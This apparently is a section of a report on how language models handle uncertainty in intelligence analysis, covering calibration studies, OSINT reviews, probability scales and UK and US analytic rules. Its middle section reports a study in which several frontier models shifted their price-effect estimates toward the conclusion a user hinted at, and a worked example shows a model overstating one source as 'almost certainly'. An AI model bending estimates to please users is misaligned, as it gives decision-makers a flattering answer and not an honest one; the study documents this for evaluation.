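The researchers calculated internal confidence by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in each part of the answer, which they could do only for GPT-4o. Taken at face value, these figures were less accurate than a constant for all four items. They might still have ranked the answers usefully, but neither score measures discrimination separately.

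The abstract calls the models overconfident, but GPT-4o must also have been underconfident about some group names if the accuracy and calibration figures cover the same answers. It got 87 percent of the names right, so its average confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most 13 points, yet the calibration error was 16. Multiplying token probabilities could cause the underconfidence, because a long name gets a lower product than a short one.

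Further training on examples usually made the results worse. GPT-4o's precision on group names fell from 87 to 68 percent, and its calibration error for campaigns rose from 25 to 48 points. Gemini was an exception on attack methods, where its precision rose from 68 to 89 percent. Some of the published figures look unreliable. The trained GPT-4o and Mistral have identical scores on all four items, which is unlikely for two different models. In the generation task, the trained GPT-4o has a Brier score of 1.00 for attack methods, which means that every answer was wrong and given with full confidence. Its calibration error should then be 100 points, but the reported figure is 87.

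Mezzi and colleagues also ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of zero and concluded that the models were inconsistent. The evidence for this is thin, because the 90 percent intervals for the average scores were at most 3 points wide for extraction and 6 for generation. But a stable average can hide unstable answers, since a model could name the wrong group in a different report each time. An analyst would need to know how many reports got a different answer when the prompt was run again.

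The generation results matter most for people who ask a chatbot who was behind an attack. The three models named the right country for 70 to 78 percent of the groups. Gemini and Mistral correctly identified whether a group was criminal, state-backed or engaged in spying only 2 percent of the time. Random guessing among three options would score far higher, so the models' labels probably didn't match the dataset's. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better on both tasks.

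### Requests that push towards one conclusion

Intelligence customers sometimes hint to analysts which answer they want. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested whether such hints change a model's conclusions. They generated about 14,500 records of hospital prices before and after a merger, so they knew the right answer. Prices rose by about 7 to 10 percent in three departments and not at all in three others, for an average increase of 4.17 percent by the end of the period.

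Fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI analysed the data by writing and running code. A neutral prompt asked whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. Two other prompts kept the same data and question, but one added that the user wanted to show that they do, and the other that they do not. Most models answered each prompt 30 times, and the researchers repeated the test with the hospitals relabelled as shops, which gave 2,160 responses in total.

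For each model, they measured how far the negative prompt moved the estimate:

shift = (neutral estimate − estimate under the negative prompt) / neutral estimate

If a model estimates a rise of 2 percent under the neutral prompt and 0.5 percent under the negative one, the shift is 0.75. If the hint doesn't change the estimate, the shift is zero.

The models that were most accurate under the neutral prompt often shifted the most. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all cut their estimates sharply when the user wanted to show no effect. The positive prompt tended to inflate estimates. The pattern also appeared in the retail version, so it doesn't depend on what the models had learned about hospital mergers.

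Allen and Peterson suggest that the same abilities produce both the accuracy and the shift. A model that knows several defensible ways to analyse the data can choose a good one and get the right answer, but it also has more ways to reach the answer the user wants. A model that reads context well will also pick up the hint more easily. Allen and Peterson did not test this explanation, and there are simpler ones. "Use the attached dataset to show this effect" is close to an instruction, and stronger models follow instructions better. The measure also favours some weak models, because a model that finds no effect under the neutral prompt has no finding to abandon.

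They respond to the point about instructions by saying that a helpful analyst can present a finding sympathetically without changing the estimate. That is the right standard for intelligence work, and Britain's published analytical standards include independence from political influence. If a customer asks a model to make the case that an attack is coming, the model may give a higher estimate than the evidence supports, and the text will not show that the wording of the request raised it.

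The study used price data, not intelligence, and asked for estimates of an effect, not likelihood terms. But it recommends putting the same question in neutral, confirming and disconfirming forms, a check that would be easy to apply to intelligence analysis. If a model calls an event "unlikely" when asked how likely it is and "likely" when asked to show that it will happen, the analyst shouldn't use either term without going back to the evidence.

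### Drafted reports and verified ones

Open-source intelligence comes from public or commercially available material. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies and distinguishes drafting a report from producing verified intelligence. In a verified product, a reader can trace every claim to its source, the confidence levels are calibrated, disagreements between sources are visible, and an analyst has checked for errors and planted material. Models can draft reports, but none of the studies showed a system that fully met this standard.

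Of the 48 studies the review examined in detail, only one had measured how often an open-source intelligence system made things up. That system used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and retrieved documents from a private collection. Its rate was 4 percent, and 96 percent of its citations were accurate. A sentence with an accurate citation can still overstate confidence, for example if it uses "almost certainly" where the document uses "may".

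The most realistic test in the review is CyberThreat-Eval, which follows the steps security analysts take at Microsoft. Models sorted 488 articles by importance, searched 55 web pages in depth and then drafted threat reports. No model produced reports that analysts would accept on complex questions of who was responsible. The models had trouble telling apart groups with similar methods and expressing confidence in a way that would help the reader. On a multiple-choice test of security knowledge, by contrast, GPT-4o scored 91 percent and human experts averaged 72.

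Analysts' checks may also miss errors. In another study in the review, ten professional threat hunters were as likely to believe machine-written fake threat reports as real ones. Ten people are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the result is a reason to test human review before relying on it.

Palmieri and colleagues chose their studies by expert judgment, so another team might have chosen a different set. Fourteen of the 74 studies concern unrelated fields such as surgery and quantum computing, and most of the 74 date from 2023 to 2025. The review therefore shows that none of these studies demonstrated a system that meets the standard, but it is weak evidence about whether the strongest models of late 2026 could meet it.

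### One source and "almost certainly"

Suppose an agency receives a report from a new source, who says he is certain that a militia will move its rockets to the border by the end of the month. No other evidence supports or contradicts him. A model summarising the file writes, "The militia will almost certainly move its rockets to the border this month." The summary presents the source's certainty as the agency's own judgment, and on the US scale "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95 percent.

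The evidence supports much less. Say the analysts had put the chance of such a move at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, before the report came in. They think this source would send such a report 80 percent of the time if the militia planned the move, and 10 percent of the time if it didn't. Then:

odds after the report = (1/4) × (0.80 / 0.10) = 2

probability = 2 / (1 + 2) = 67 percent

That is "likely" on the US, British and NATO scales. Reaching 95 percent from the same starting odds would require a report 76 times as probable if the militia planned the move as if it didn't, and hardly any new source deserves that much trust.

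The factor of eight is itself a guess, because the source has no record. If the report were only three times as probable under a real plan, the answer would be 43 percent, and if it were 16 times as probable, 80 percent. On the US scale this range runs from "unlikely" to the top of "likely", which is a good reason to rate analytic confidence as low. An American analyst, who has to keep the two ratings in separate sentences, could write:

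"The militia will likely move its rockets to the border by the end of the month. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on one uncorroborated report from a source with no track record. Imagery of launchers leaving their depot would raise our confidence."

The last sentence follows the 2007 version of Directive 203, which, according to the research paper that ODNI released in 2024, asked analysts to name signs that would raise or lower their confidence. To repair the model's draft, the analyst has to replace "almost certainly" as well as add "we have low confidence", because the two phrases don't fit together.

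A second, independent report of the same quality would raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94 percent, which is "very likely". A news article that repeats the first source's claim would leave the probability at 67 percent. A model that searches the web could count the article as independent confirmation, so the analyst needs to know where each item came from.

### What British officials wanted to know

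The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, studied how analysts should explain such uncertainty to ministers and senior officials. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for the British government, and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ commissioned it. For the study, published as *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) interviewed or held focus groups with 30 people, including intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a fictional election threat based on invented output from a machine learning classifier.

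Officials generally trusted AI more to spot events than to explain their causes. They were more willing to rely on a finding when a non-AI source corroborated it. Their technical knowledge varied widely, and they wanted strong assurance about a system's performance before acting on its results. The study also warns that an early AI-based prediction of an imminent attack could set an official's view of the threat, and that this view could persist even after human analysts had judged the risk to be lower. An unsupported "almost certainly" could have the same effect.

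Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations:

- The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets British analytical standards, should write guidance on uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence, with standard wording for caveats and a threshold for telling readers that AI was involved.
- Assessments should stay readable for non-specialists, with technical detail available on request.
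- The UK Intelligence Assessment Academy should find out what training analysts need.
- Decision-makers and their staff should get basic training in AI and in how agencies check it.
- Officials should be able to have a short expert briefing before major decisions that depend on AI-enriched intelligence.
- The government should accredit AI systems used in analysis, with minimum requirements for robustness, security, transparency and a record of known bias.

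The recommendation on wording applies most directly to probability terms. A reader who sees "likely" in an assessment might want to know whether an analyst or a model chose it, but labels would soon lose their meaning if they appeared on every sentence that software touched. Agencies could require disclosure only when the model's output affected the judgment itself.

The study recorded what officials said and did while researchers watched, which may have made them more careful. The exercise used a classifier, so it is weak evidence of how officials respond to a fluent paragraph from a language model. The study also didn't test whether any wording gave officials a more accurate idea of the probability.

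The UK government announced the study and its call for more training and guidance. In March 2025, it published PHIA's analytical standards and PHIA's explanation of the Probability Yardstick and confidence ratings. Hughes and colleagues had already described all three as existing practice in 2024, so their publication is not good evidence that the government acted on the recommendations. It is unclear whether PHIA has since written the guidance on AI. In the United States, *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory report, addresses the related question of how models should express uncertainty to analysts.

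### Who answers for a model's "likely"

Published British rules place the duty on the analyst. Under PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, everyone in the profession who does all-source assessment is subject to the common standards and uses the Probability Yardstick in their products. This implies that a "likely" drafted by a model becomes the analyst's own term once it appears in an assessment. Hughes and colleagues similarly conclude, as a research finding rather than a rule, that the body producing an assessment remains responsible for weighing the accuracy and error rates of any AI it used.

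The UK government says the yardstick exists so that readers understand a judgment as the analyst intends. An analyst who keeps a model's word therefore has to mean it in the official sense. This is difficult with "unlikely", because models tend to give the word a lower probability than the yardstick does. The guidance also objects to sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which imply a judgment without stating one, so an analyst has to rewrite them whether they came from a model or a person.

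The published standards also require assessments to be auditable, which the UK government explains as fully referenced, so that solid evidence supports each judgment. A model's statement that something is likely is not such evidence, so the analyst needs the underlying sources. Keeping the model's draft with the final text would show later reviewers whether anyone had reconsidered the probability term.

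American rules point the same way, but less directly. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, a directive on the agencies' use of AI, bans unlawful discriminatory bias in their systems and leaves analytic bias to Directive 203 and its implementing guidance. The agencies' existing analytic standards therefore still apply to judgments that AI helped produce. On that reading, "almost certainly" must carry its official meaning whether a model or a person wrote the draft. The directive's provision on bias doesn't settle whether an analyst must tell readers that a model chose the phrase.

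Interim American guidance from October 2024 deals with other matters. It requires agencies to acquire general-purpose models lawfully, protect information about Americans and regularly review their use of the models, according to *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance Regarding the Acquisition and Use* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a public tracker of AI rules. AGORA marks its summary as awaiting a second editor's check, so it is a weaker source than the guidance itself.

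A former analyst wrote in The Cipher Brief that few assessments used the Directive 203 framework. Press accounts like this are better evidence of what analysts do than of what the rules require, and the directive binds analysts regardless. If the account is right, though, a model trained on past assessments would learn analysts' habits instead of the official scale.

The public record doesn't show how NATO treats model-drafted assessments, because the available text of its intelligence doctrine predates analysts' use of language models for drafting. An analyst from a member state who sends NATO such an assessment can follow national rules on responsibility for the wording, but still has to check each term against NATO's probability scale.
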